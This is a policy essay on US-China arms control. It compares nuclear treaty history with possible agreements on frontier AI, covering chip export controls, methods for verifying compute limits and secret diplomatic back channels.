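In July 2020 the United States and Russia each had about 6,000 nuclear warheads, counting retired ones, and China had roughly 300. Fu Cong, then head of the arms control department of China's foreign ministry, said that if the United States came down to China's level, "China would be happy to participate the next day". He added that he knew this would not happen, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Russian Arms Control Working Groups Meet*.

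China has since doubled its arsenal, but its argument has hardly changed. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. That month the Chinese ambassador Shen Jian said China would not join disarmament negotiations "at this stage" (Fortune, 2026). In a speech in Geneva, he called on the countries with the largest arsenals to make deep, verifiable and legally binding cuts first, to create conditions for others to join (Shen, 2026, *Remarks by H.E. Amb. SHEN Jian at the High-Level Segment*).

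Both governments prefer agreements that mostly restrict the other. The one binding agreement Shen offered was a treaty in which the nuclear powers would promise not to use nuclear weapons first against each other. China already has that policy, so the treaty would require little of it, while the United States would have to give up the option of first use in extreme circumstances. Washington wants limits on the number of weapons and more openness, which would require more of China.

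China has a serious reason to dislike openness. Zhao (2026) explains in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot* that American debates about the ability to disarm an opponent's nuclear forces have increased Beijing's fears. A country with a small arsenal depends more on hiding it, so the same inspection would be more dangerous for China than for the United States. A Chinese AI company could object for a similar reason if inspectors from a more advanced country asked to see its methods.

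Arguing that it is behind also gives China time to build. Since 2021 analysts have found more than 300 new missile silos in western China, and van der Horst and Niu report that American experts consider such rapid growth destabilising whatever the totals. A country that refuses limits until it has caught up may prompt its rival to start building again. Van der Horst and Niu describe two possible solutions. The United States and Russia could cut their warheads in return for a Chinese freeze, or all three could accept a common ceiling that left China room to grow. Van der Horst and Niu doubt that these proposals would satisfy Washington and Moscow.

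American and Chinese officials met in Washington on 6 November 2023 to discuss nuclear arms control, their first such meeting in almost five years. They announced no result and set no date for another (Kuramitsu, 2023, *China, U.S. Hold Rare Arms Control Talks*). The Americans wanted to know more about China's growing arsenal, and one of them said afterwards, "I wouldn't say we learned anything new". The Chinese delegation spoke of mutual respect. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Hold Consultations on Arms Control and Non-proliferation* (2023) also lists export control among the topics, so American restrictions on technology may have come up even in these talks.

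China suspended nuclear arms talks with the United States on 17 July 2024. Foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said that American arms sales to Taiwan had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere", according to DW's *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales* (2024). The month before, Washington had approved $300 million in spare parts for Taiwan's F-16 fighters and $360 million in drones and loitering munitions, which circle an area before striking. Lin said that China would keep communicating on arms control if the United States respected its "core interests" (Liang, 2024, *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*).

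Taiwan may not have been the only reason China suspended the talks. Kulacki (2024), in *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why*, argues that Lin was complaining about the whole relationship, including tariffs, American military activity near China and restrictions on technology. The talks had also given Beijing little. A government disappointed by a dialogue could suspend it over Taiwan, lose almost nothing and gain some credit at home.

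China's position may have softened in November 2026, when Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin announced in Shenzhen that their countries would hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), Xi did not repeat the demand that Washington and Moscow make deep cuts before China would take part in arms control. Trump told Fox News that the Chinese had offered to stop building if he gave up 2,000 weapons. If that is accurate, China is asking for much less than it did in 2020. China has more than 600 warheads and the United States more than 5,000, according to The Brandon Sun's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026), so the United States would still have about five times as many as China after such a cut.

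Only Trump has described this offer, and he called the cut "a hard thing to do". The declaration gave no timetable for the dialogue and did not mention treaty negotiations, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). American officials had also said in September that they were quietly discussing China's arsenal and an alleged nuclear test with Beijing. CNN reported that China had proposed exchanging visits to nuclear laboratories, but senior Chinese officials denied it (Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026)).

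### Separate talks or one relationship

In diplomacy, linkage means making progress on one issue depend on another. China regularly links security talks to the state of the wider relationship. In 2022, it suspended military and climate talks over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

Chinese officials have a reasonable case for withholding talks. They see little point in negotiating restraint with a government that is arming what they regard as a Chinese province. Talks that make confrontation safer might also encourage Washington to confront China more often. And China, as the weaker party, has fewer ways to apply pressure, and withholding talks is one of them.

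The usual American view is that governments most need talks about catastrophic risk when they are quarrelling about everything else. After the suspension in 2024, a State Department spokesman said that tying arms control to Taiwan "undermines strategic stability". If either side can stop safety talks over any dispute, the talks will tend to fail just before a crisis. A nuclear accident or an escaped AI system would harm both countries regardless of their differences over Taiwan.

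Washington advises keeping arms control separate from other disputes, but it has not always done so itself. Johnson called off the missile talks in 1968 because Soviet-led troops had invaded Czechoslovakia, and the Biden administration broke off a strategic dialogue with Moscow after Russia invaded Ukraine. In May 2026 Trump said he was holding back a Taiwan arms package worth $12 billion to $14 billion, and called it "a very good negotiating chip" (Davenport, 2026, *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*). He had just discussed such sales with Xi, although Ronald Reagan had assured Taiwan in 1982 that Washington would not do so. American officials will now find it harder to tell Beijing that Taiwan and arms control are separate subjects.

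Linkage can also make a deal possible, as it did when the SALT talks covered both missile defences and offensive missiles. A deal on defences alone would have made the United States give up its better technology while the Soviet force kept growing, and a deal on offensive missiles alone would have made Moscow stop building while American defences improved. Combining the two let each government get what it wanted by giving up something the other wanted. Nixon's officials had defended the missile-defence programme as a bargaining chip, and in 1972 they traded most of it away.

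The package worked partly because limiting either kind of weapon made it safer to limit the other. Nixon also tried a looser linkage in early 1969, when he sought to tie progress on arms control to progress on Vietnam and the Middle East. The missile talks opened that November with neither conflict settled.

By this standard, chips belong in a negotiation on frontier AI. Computing power helps determine how capable a model a country can train, so limits on training and the supply of chips directly affect each other. Including Taiwan is harder to justify, because an arms sale to Taipei does not change what an escaped AI system could do, although it could easily determine whether Chinese officials attend talks about that risk.

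### Chips and the AI talks

The Chinese delegation went to Geneva in 2024 hoping, in Singer's account, to get American export controls lifted. The United States has since both loosened and tightened them. A January 2026 rule let companies sell some advanced chips to China if they paid the US government a share of the revenue and sent the chips through the United States for testing. By the May summit, according to Fudan University's researchers, the Commerce Department had reportedly cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips each. That would allow up to about 750,000 chips in all.

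Nvidia had not delivered any when the Fudan researchers wrote later that month. Trump, like Bessent in November, attributed the lack of orders to China's wish to develop its own chips. The researchers agree that this was part of the reason, but they also cite Chinese fears that someone could tamper with the chips during testing and Beijing's reluctance to accept American authority over its suppliers. Chinese-made chips accounted for more than 41% of AI chip shipments in China in 2025. The offer therefore gained Washington little goodwill, because Beijing wanted normal market access and Washington was selling permission that it could withdraw.

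The Fudan researchers describe chips as the most easily checked test of each government's sincerity in the AI talks. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the same day Washington's new limits on renting computing power to Chinese companies took effect. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the meeting also followed the sudden resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. Even so, the presidents spoke warmly of each other, and neither cancelled the dialogue. Beijing has complained about the chip controls but has not made their removal a condition for AI talks, a milder approach than it took to the nuclear talks in 2024.

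In October, China's commerce ministry proposed its own restrictions on exports of 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne. Technology that is already public would be exempt. Beijing could relax these restrictions in return for American concessions, though access to its critical minerals is probably worth more to Washington. Both governments face a deadline on trade because their truce expires on 10 January 2027.

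### What to do with the export controls

Chris McGuire, the former Biden official, would keep chip controls out of the safety talks. Bessent did so when he proposed the incident channel, which made the proposal simpler because neither government needs to settle the chip dispute before reporting an accident. Keeping chip controls out would be harder in talks about limits on training, because a ceiling on computing power would regulate the same thing as the export controls. Chinese negotiators could hardly treat a limit on their companies' computing power as separate from US efforts to reduce it. They would also have to explain at home why they had accepted a limit and received nothing in return.

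Washington could instead use the controls as leverage, keeping or tightening them until China accepts limits on frontier models. Bessent came close to this reasoning in May when he said the American lead was why China was interested in guardrails. The delays at Z.AI and Moonshot suggest that the controls are hurting Chinese developers. But such pressure works only if China believes the controls will end once it complies. The United States adopted them to stay ahead, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said after the May summit that it would be "dumb" to sell America's best technology to a country that could copy it and overtake the United States. Chinese leaders could reasonably conclude that the controls would remain no matter what they promised on safety. They would then do better to invest in domestic chips, and the leverage would shrink as those chips improved.

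The remaining option is for Washington to relax its export controls, allowing China more computing power, in return for limits on frontier models that both countries accept. This is the closest equivalent to the SALT package, and it would give Beijing a reason to sign while it is behind. Washington has already granted access in exchange for a share of H200 revenue, so it can't claim that access to chips is non-negotiable. Congress may object, since a House committee has advanced a bill to tighten controls on chipmaking equipment.

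The strongest objection is that Washington could not take the chips back. If China received several hundred thousand H200s and then secretly broke its promise, it would have a smaller gap to close and more computing power to close it with. The United States would have given up part of its lead for nothing, which is what American officials feared from Gromyko's proposal in 1946. Releasing the chips in batches, each after Chinese laboratories had met an agreed condition, would reduce the loss but not prevent it.

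Rented computing power would be safer to trade. A Chinese company that trains its models in a data centre in Malaysia or Indonesia depends on the operator for continued access, which Washington could have cut off within hours of finding a violation. The November rule restricts this kind of access, so the United States could offer licences under it and cancel them if China broke the agreement. Beijing would dislike the dependence, as it did with the H200. It might want its own concession to be equally easy to withdraw, as licences for critical minerals would be, so that each government had something to lose by cheating.

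## Believing that a deal could be checked

Washington could offer China computing power in exchange for limits on frontier models only if it could check whether Chinese laboratories kept to those limits, and Beijing would want to check American laboratories too. Negotiators usually write detailed verification rules late, but unless leaders believe much earlier that workable rules are possible, neither side will see a deal as an option.

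Leaders can have good reason to accept a deal even if they aren't certain the other side will comply. In the invented figures used earlier for the AI race, a deal was worth +20 and losing the race −100. A government that gives itself an 80% chance of winning, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 5%, values racing at about +7. It should take the deal if it thinks the chance of the other side cheating and winning is below about 11%. But if it puts the chance of catastrophe below about 4%, it would refuse even a deal that nobody could break, so better verification helps only when a government already has something to gain from an agreement.

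A government also needs less proof to open talks than to sign. Before signing, its officials will want to know how often the instruments would miss a violation or raise a false alarm. To open talks, they only need good reason to think both sides could settle such questions. American, British and Soviet leaders began negotiating a nuclear test ban on that weaker basis in 1958.

### The 1958 Conference of Experts

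Early that year President Eisenhower's advisers disagreed about whether anyone could police a test ban. According to Wheeler, Harold Stassen, the president's disarmament adviser, cited scientists such as I. I. Rabi, who thought eight to twelve monitoring stations in the Soviet Union and a similar number in the United States would be enough. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, answered that Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence wanted many more. In April Eisenhower proposed that scientists from both sides study the problem together, and Khrushchev agreed.

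The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. The Western team had three Americans, two Britons, a Frenchman and a Canadian, plus technical advisers. The Soviet team included scientists from Eastern Europe and an experienced diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin. The experts considered only whether instruments could detect violations of a nuclear test ban, and left the decision on whether to ban tests to the governments.

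A nuclear explosion in the air spreads radioactive dust and pressure waves that instruments can pick up thousands of kilometres away. An underground explosion shakes the ground, but so does an earthquake. The experts hoped to tell them apart by the first movement of the ground, because an explosion pushes outwards in every direction, while an earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others. The experts concluded that about 170 land stations and ten ships could detect explosions down to one kiloton in the atmosphere and five kilotons underground. (The Hiroshima bomb was about 15 kilotons.) Inspectors would visit the site of tremors that the instruments could not identify.

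The day after the conference ended, Eisenhower offered to negotiate, and formal talks opened on 31 October. Wheeler notes that the technical questions about verification were still unresolved.

The experts' findings on underground tests soon proved too optimistic. They had seismic records from only one contained underground explosion, an American test of 1.7 kilotons in 1957. In the weeks before the talks, the United States rushed through 37 more tests in Nevada, some of them underground. The new records showed that the first ground movement was harder to read than the experts had assumed, which meant that many more earthquakes would look like possible explosions. American scientists now thought the network could reliably identify underground explosions only above about 20 kilotons.

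When American negotiators presented the new data in January 1959, Soviet delegates suspected it was a pretext for backing out. Then Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, calculated that a country could muffle a test by a factor of as much as 300 by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. A second group of experts met at the end of 1959 and broke up without agreeing.

If the instruments left more tremors unexplained, inspectors would have to make more visits. The Soviet government kept even street maps of its major cities secret, so it saw each visit as a chance for inspectors to spy. In December 1962 Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year, believing that American negotiators had indicated this would be enough. The Americans wanted eight to ten, then seven. By then the number depended as much on what the US Senate and the Soviet leadership would accept as on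 seismology.

After the Cuban missile crisis, the American and Soviet leaders wanted a nuclear test ban enough to accept one that left out underground tests. Each country could monitor tests elsewhere with its own equipment, so the 1963 treaty required no inspectors. In 1974 the two countries agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the US Senate approved the limit only in 1990, after the two governments had negotiated detailed verification protocols. In 1999 the Senate rejected a ban on all nuclear tests, partly because opponents said that monitoring could not catch every violation.

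The 1958 experts therefore got an important part of the science wrong and still made negotiation possible. They might have prevented some of the negotiators' later disputes if they had stressed how little data they had and agreed on what to do when more came in.

### A ban that nobody could inspect

At the other extreme, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provided for no inspections. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

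R Street's *AI Dialogue with China*, a commentary from a free-market think tank in Washington, says the Soviet Union started a huge secret weapons programme immediately after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. A senior scientist defected in 1989 and described the programme to British intelligence, and Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

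R Street concludes that the countries that kept their word were constrained while the one that cheated gained an advantage. But the United States had already renounced biological weapons on its own in 1969, when President Nixon's officials saw little military use for them. It could sign a treaty without inspections because it was giving up something it no longer wanted. Washington and Beijing both still want frontier AI, so neither could sensibly accept a limit on it without a way to check that the other was complying.

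### What an AI agreement could check

Inspectors can't tell what a model might do by looking inside it. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a briefing by the United Nations' science advisers, notes that even developers struggle to verify many properties of their own models. It describes computing power as more promising to check, because building a frontier model takes large numbers of specialised chips.

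*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four parts. Inspectors have to confirm that declared models came from the training their owners describe, confirm that those models have the required properties, account for all the work done in known data centres, and make sure there are no secret ones. A government that wants to cheat will pick whichever part is weakest, so even accurate monitoring of known data centres achieves little if the other side has a hidden one.

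| Promise | Possible check | Readiness in late 2026 | What could escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare all AI chips | Compare factory and sales records with the chips found in data centres | Possible with existing methods if both sides open their records | Chips hidden or smuggled before the count |
| Stay below a limit on training | Power meters and recordings of data traffic | Research and pilot projects | Small runs, and better algorithms that need less computing |
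| Run only approved models | Repeat random samples of the recorded work | Small pilots | Copies running on undeclared chips |
| Test models before release | Run agreed tests, then check that the released model is the same one | Tests exist but are unreliable | Dangerous abilities that the tests miss |

An inspector could look for AI training by putting a meter on a data centre's power supply, outside the chips themselves. In most large training runs, thousands of chips calculate, exchange results and begin again in step, so the power they draw rises and falls in a regular rhythm that a program can search for. Chips answering users' questions draw power less regularly. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested this method against operators who hid a training run among other work. The program caught most of the disguised runs within a day. The best disguise escaped detection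 about one time in seven after a day, but the operator needed 93% more computing to train an equally good model.

A government that cheated this way would need nearly twice as many chips, which would make its other precautions harder. But the method relies on detecting chips that work in step, so a laboratory that learned to train well without keeping its chips in step would be harder to catch.

Every calculation uses energy, so readings from a power meter can also put a ceiling on how much computing an operator could have hidden. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives a cautious upper bound on that amount for a given power record. It notes that most earlier research measured honest operators, and that nobody knew how reliable such readings would be if an operator tried to fool the sensor.

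An inspector needs more than a power reading to know what the chips are doing. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a system that would use recorded traffic.

1. Small devices called network taps copy the data that pass between the owner's chips.
2. The taps turn each record into a hash, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the record, and from which nobody can reconstruct it. The inspecting government receives only the hashes, while the owner keeps the data.
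3. Later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random and ask the owner for the matching records.
4. The owner feeds these records into a sealed computer at the data centre. It checks them against the hashes and repeats the work with the model that the owner declared.
5. The computer gives only the answer that both governments agreed it should give, such as whether an approved model produced the recorded output.

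Random checks are much better at catching large violations than small ones. If inspectors check one record in every thousand, an owner who has falsified 10,000 records has about one chance in 22,000 of escaping detection, but one who has falsified 100 will escape about nine times in ten. Random checks are therefore better suited to detecting the training of a frontier model, which would produce enormous numbers of records, than the use of a banned model by a spy agency, which might need only a few answers.

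A mismatch could be a sign of cheating, but a faulty chip can also corrupt a record. Cankaya warns that the agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every fault as a violation. But nobody would fear being caught if inspectors excused every mismatch as a fault. The two governments would have to agree beforehand on how to investigate mismatches until they could trace each one to a malfunction or a person.

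A developer could give inspectors a hash of a finished model, run the agreed tests on it in a sealed facility, and release it if it passed. Inspectors could later check that the model on the developer's servers had the same hash. A match would prove that the developer released the model it had tested, but the tests might still have missed something. Baker and colleagues treat the question of which rules would make AI safe as a separate, unsolved problem.

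### What is ready

The oldest ways to check compliance are the closest to ready. Baker and colleagues think governments could set up protected channels for whistleblowers, interview staff and use their intelligence agencies without much new technology. A whistleblower might have exposed the Soviet biological programme years before it came to light. But these methods depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are, and a Chinese engineer who reported one would take a far greater risk than an American would.

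Chips could in principle record their own work, and many already have some of the security features this would require. But each government would have to trust the other's suppliers. Some people in Beijing already fear that Washington could tamper with the Nvidia chips it lets China buy, so they are unlikely to trust records from an American chip. Meters and taps avoid part of this problem because engineers can add them to existing machines and each government can build its own. Even so, Baker and colleagues expected that a determined state could get around the technical methods until researchers had made substantial progress on them.

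*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is more optimistic. It considers many agreements verifiable even if governments needed them very soon, given political will and some cooperation from the countries under inspection. These conditions explain much of the difference from Baker and colleagues, who asked what would work against a government determined to hide something. With inspectors in every large data centre and complete chip records, fairly crude instruments would be enough for much of the checking.

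Some of the missing engineering has begun. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026) describes the company's pilot system, which records and repeats the work of a rack of Nvidia chips. Amodo sells this kind of engineering, so its optimism is predictable. Lucid Computing, another company, has put similar equipment in a research cluster, where a government-funded team tries to defeat it and publishes the failures as well as the successes. Published tests like these are better evidence than a design on paper.

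In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of AI companies, including Dario Amodei, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked Washington to "support an international effort" to develop tools for slowing automated AI development, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signers wanted the tools built in case a slowdown became necessary.

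There is a good argument for starting work on verification before anyone agrees on limits. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), a study of three kinds of nuclear agreement and their lessons for AI, concludes that preparation could reduce the difficulties of verification to a level that arms controllers have managed before. It recommends building an incomplete system first, with the authority to close its gaps quickly once there is political will.

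### What would escape

Baker and colleagues consider only activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. To cover smaller activities, inspectors would have to check ordinary businesses, universities and eventually homes. A laboratory needs many chips to create a frontier model but far fewer to run one copy. If an employee stole a finished model, or a company published one for anyone to download, someone might need only a few servers to plan a cyberattack with it.

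Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules on mobile AI systems such as those in weapons. Military commanders are unlikely to let a rival's inspectors examine the software in a drone they expect to use against that rival. A limit on large training runs would be easier to check than a promise to keep humans in control of military decisions, but the two governments have talked much more about the promise.

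Better algorithms could eventually defeat almost any limit based on computing power. If they halved the computing needed to train a given model every year, a run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 100 in ten years, and inspectors could no longer find it by looking for giant data centres. The governments could keep lowering the limit, but they would have to inspect more and more ordinary computing. Such an agreement could give them years to address the danger in other ways, but it probably would not be a permanent solution.

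### Two proposals

A strict agreement would require a lot from both countries. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the computing used for training, track AI chips and verify how they are used. The coalition would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.

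The ban on research directly addresses the problem of better algorithms, but inspectors would find it the hardest part to police. A new algorithm can begin as a page of mathematics, which no meter would detect. The governments would have to rely on intelligence gathering and on researchers reporting each other, and each would struggle to believe that the other country's companies had stopped all such work.

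In Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the United States and China pause AI training. The project's announcement, *AI 2040*, calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, explains that the two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace existing ones through sales records, and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres that both could inspect. Auditors would also work in the chip factories. Both countries would then gradually raise a shared limit on AI capabilities. Alexander estimates that the necessary monitoring technology is one to two years away.

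The project expects the two governments to find about 98.5% of existing chips, but the remainder might still matter. The discussion under *Additional research for Plan A* quotes an estimate that a competent Chinese effort begun a year before the deal could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing without leaving unambiguous evidence. The middle estimate was equivalent to about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, before allowing for the chance of detection. According to Baker and colleagues, frontier developers were using roughly hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025. A hidden project could therefore have more chips than the most advanced public projects had then.

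Plan A proposes making the legal projects so much larger than any secret one that a secret project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. It also proposes restricting new algorithms that might help a secret project. The first measure is plausible if the chip count is roughly right. Plan A says that members of its team disagreed about covert projects and that the team remains very uncertain about them.

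Alexander describes the arrangement as "trustless", meaning that it should work even if each side expects the other to cheat. Friedman disputes this in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, arguing that each government would still have to trust the initial count of chips, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and whoever settled disputes. He adds that monitoring can show whether a country has broken a rule but can't give it a reason to keep accepting the rule as its leaders and relative power change. He is right on both points, but arms treaties have worked without removing either problem. A government needs enough evidence to make cheating not worth the risk for the other side, which is less than Plan A promises.

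### The argument that the honest side loses

Dodge and Hochberg think meaningful verification is almost impossible between adversaries, because the same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign, which leaves an inspector nothing to count. They also expect that American courts and companies would make the United States obey an agreement, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that China did not. R Street argues that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, and that nobody could tell a research programme that complied with a treaty from one that broke it. It wants the two governments to keep talking but sign nothing binding.

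Limits on how people use a model would be hard to check. A promise never to use AI for cyberattacks, for example, would be close to the Biological Weapons Convention in practice, because each side could break it in private with tools it was allowed to own. Limits on large training runs would be easier to check because governments can count chips and measure power, although neither measure tracks a model's abilities as closely as tonnage tracked the strength of a naval fleet.

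Dodge and Hochberg's own policy also depends on controlling chips. They want strict export controls on hardware, cloud computing and chips already in use. If Washington can track chips well enough to keep them out of China, it can track many of them for an agreement. They point out that chips get past the current controls, and cite three men whom Singapore charged over the destination of servers thought to contain restricted Nvidia chips. Smuggling would weaken both export controls and an agreement. It would do less damage under an agreement if Beijing opened its factories and sales records to inspection, but if Beijing intended to cheat, it would hide the most important ones.

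The unequal risk of exposure is harder to dismiss. An American company that broke an agreement would be much more likely to be exposed by employees, journalists or the courts than a secret Chinese project would. Washington should therefore insist on physical checks and use whistleblowers only as a supplement. It should also compare a deal with having no deal, in which case Beijing could build whatever it liked without having to hide it.

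A government that detects a violation may still not respond. Dodge and Hochberg recall that other governments knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles and did little about it. Paul Nitze, a veteran American arms negotiator, defended the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 1988 by telling the Senate that verification was good enough if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond effectively. By that test, a government can tolerate a few hidden missiles, and it could tolerate some hidden AI chips if they would take years to matter. But if AI began improving itself very quickly, a few months' warning might not be enough.

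A country can also leave an agreement openly, as Japan did with the Washington Naval Treaty, R Street's example. Better inspectors would not have saved that treaty. An AI agreement would need terms that let each country recover if the other left, such as the right to restart its own training at once.

### A joint study

The two governments could repeat the useful part of the 1958 conference without first agreeing to limit anything. American and Chinese engineers could install meters and taps on a rack of chips that neither country needed to protect. Each team could then try to hide a training run from the other. They would learn which methods of hiding worked and how often honest operators set off an alarm. The study would fit within the SI Dialogue because the two sides would only be exchanging information. R Street would probably object that it could gradually lead to binding limits, which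 supporters of a treaty would hope for.

Researchers outside government have begun to study how the two countries might cooperate on verification. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), published on 24 November 2026 by Chinese, American and other experts, argues that such cooperation could widen the range of risks on which the countries can work together. That is a reasonable hope, but neither government appears to have publicly proposed an official study, and a joint paper can't settle whether either country's security agencies would let verification equipment in.

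Those agencies would worry most about secrets. In 1955 Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union photograph each other's territory from the air, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan as a cover for espionage. Fear of losing secrets also helped defeat an inspection system for biological weapons in 2001, when the United States said the draft would put its defence work and its companies' confidential information at risk. AI companies have even more to protect. A frontier model is such a large file that leaking it slowly from a data centre might take decades, but a valuable training method might fit on a page.

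Cankaya's hashes and sealed computers are meant to let inspectors check a claim without seeing the secrets behind it. No one has shown that they would withstand two of the world's most capable intelligence services. China might worry about this more than the United States, as it does with nuclear inspections, and it could also fear that a list of its data centres would be used to choose targets. The United States would fear that Chinese engineers would learn from the joint tests how to evade the instruments.

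A study could also become an excuse for delay. *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s* (Evangelista 1990) found that the superpowers were close to agreement on the main terms of a disarmament treaty in May 1955, but that the US government did not then want one. A government that does not want a treaty can always ask for better verification. The two sides could reduce this risk by giving the engineers a deadline and deciding beforehand what error rates would be low enough to justify talks.

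The United States and the Soviet Union eventually tested verification methods together on nuclear weapons, which are more secret than AI chips. For years Washington had suspected Moscow of exceeding the 150-kiloton limit set by a 1974 treaty. In August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American nuclear explosion in Nevada, and a month later Americans measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The scientists compared their methods for measuring the size of a blast, under rules meant to keep them from learning how the other side's bomb worked. Two years later the governments signed the verification protocols that allowed the treaty to enter into force.

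## Back channels and unofficial talks

An open offer to negotiate can make a government look weak, so leaders have often explored terms in secret or let people outside government raise an idea first, as Norman Cousins did between Kennedy and Khrushchev.

### Authority and secrecy

Two questions separate the main kinds of talks: whether the speakers have their leaders' authority, and whether the talks are secret.

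| | The talks are public knowledge | The talks are secret |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers have their leaders' authority | Track 1 | Back channel |
| Speakers represent only themselves | Track 2, or Track 1.5 if officials attend in a private capacity | Private contacts, which become a back channel if leaders authorise them |

*Back-Channel Negotiation* (Wanis-St. John, 2006) defines a back channel as an official negotiation that the parties hold in secret, alongside or instead of the public one. The negotiators tend to be closer to the leaders than ordinary diplomats are, so they can explore more options and commit to a tentative deal sooner.

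Participants in Track 2 talks can't commit their governments to anything. They can suggest ideas that their governments are free to disown, learn what the other side means by a term, and gain experience they may later use as government advisers. But they may not be able to tell whether a friendly answer reflects official thinking or only one professor's opinion. Track 1.5 talks reduce this problem because officials attend, although they can't make promises there either.

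Private contacts can become official. In 1985 South Africa's justice minister, Jacobus Coetsee, began meeting the imprisoned Nelson Mandela, and only later told President P. W. Botha. Botha authorised the talks but at first insisted on hiding them from the rest of his cabinet.

### Kissinger and Dobrynin

By the end of 1970 the official missile talks had stalled over whether to limit missile defences first, as Moscow wanted, or together with offensive missiles. President Nixon bypassed his chief negotiator, Gerard Smith, and used a private channel between his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, and the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, which had been open since February 1969.

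On 9 January 1971 Kissinger offered an agreement on defences if Moscow would stop building new land-based missile launchers while the two sides negotiated limits on offensive weapons. According to Garrity and Mahan's *Nixon and Arms Control*, Dobrynin confirmed a month later that the Soviet leadership accepted the link in principle. Nixon announced the breakthrough on 20 May.

Secrecy let Nixon settle on a compromise before anyone could campaign against it. Some American officials wanted a deal on defences alone, others wanted to ban multiple warheads, and their disagreements had already reached the newspapers. Kissinger could also press for a missile deal by slowing down separate talks on Berlin, which mattered to Moscow. Another motive was credit, which Nixon's secret recordings show he was determined not to share with the State Department.

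The arrangement nearly broke down in May. The Soviet chief delegate, Vladimir Semenov, described a proposal to Smith at dinner and then discussed it for five hours on a boat trip. The proposal was close to what Kissinger had offered Dobrynin, but Smith didn't know about Kissinger's offer and thought the proposal was a new Soviet one. In a telephone call published by the U.S. State Department, Kissinger complained to Dobrynin that he could not correct Smith because "no one knows I have talked with you". Dobrynin insisted that Semenov had no authority to make an offer. Arms Control Wonk's *Gerard C. Smith* argues that Semenov knew about the secret talks and was looking for a better deal from the official delegation.

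Kissinger finally told Smith on 19 May, the day before the announcement. According to Smith's record, published by the U.S. State Department, he liked the result but thought the drafting so loose that he would take no responsibility for it. Secretary of State William Rogers was more upset. He said he did not need to take part, but "I do have to be informed".

Smith was right about the drafting. Kissinger had wanted the Soviet letter to say that the two sides would conclude both agreements at the same time, but he settled for Dobrynin's assurances. Within days, Soviet negotiators in Vienna said they would discuss the freeze only after finishing the agreement on defences.

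Kissinger also lacked expert help. Burr (2007), in *Kissinger Conspired with Soviet Ambassador to Keep Secretary of State in the Dark*, points out that Dobrynin could consult foreign ministry specialists who knew about the talks, while Kissinger would not discuss them with State Department specialists. Kissinger at first agreed to leave submarine-launched missiles out of the freeze, which caused serious complications later. In AI talks, a negotiator working alone could make a similar mistake by accepting a limit on training runs that left out the computing finished models use to answer questions.

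### The secret trip to Beijing

The United States and China had no diplomatic relations in 1970, so Nixon and Kissinger first had to find someone to carry a message. Burr (2002) says they tried Romania's government and a friend of Kissinger's with contacts at the Chinese embassy in Paris before getting through via Pakistan's president. A message from Premier Zhou Enlai reached Washington in December, but he did not answer the American reply until late April 1971.

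In July, Kissinger made a public visit to Pakistan. He claimed to be ill so he could disappear for two days, and left for the airport at about three in the morning, according to a member of his party in ChinaFile's *The First American Official to Visit China since 1949*.

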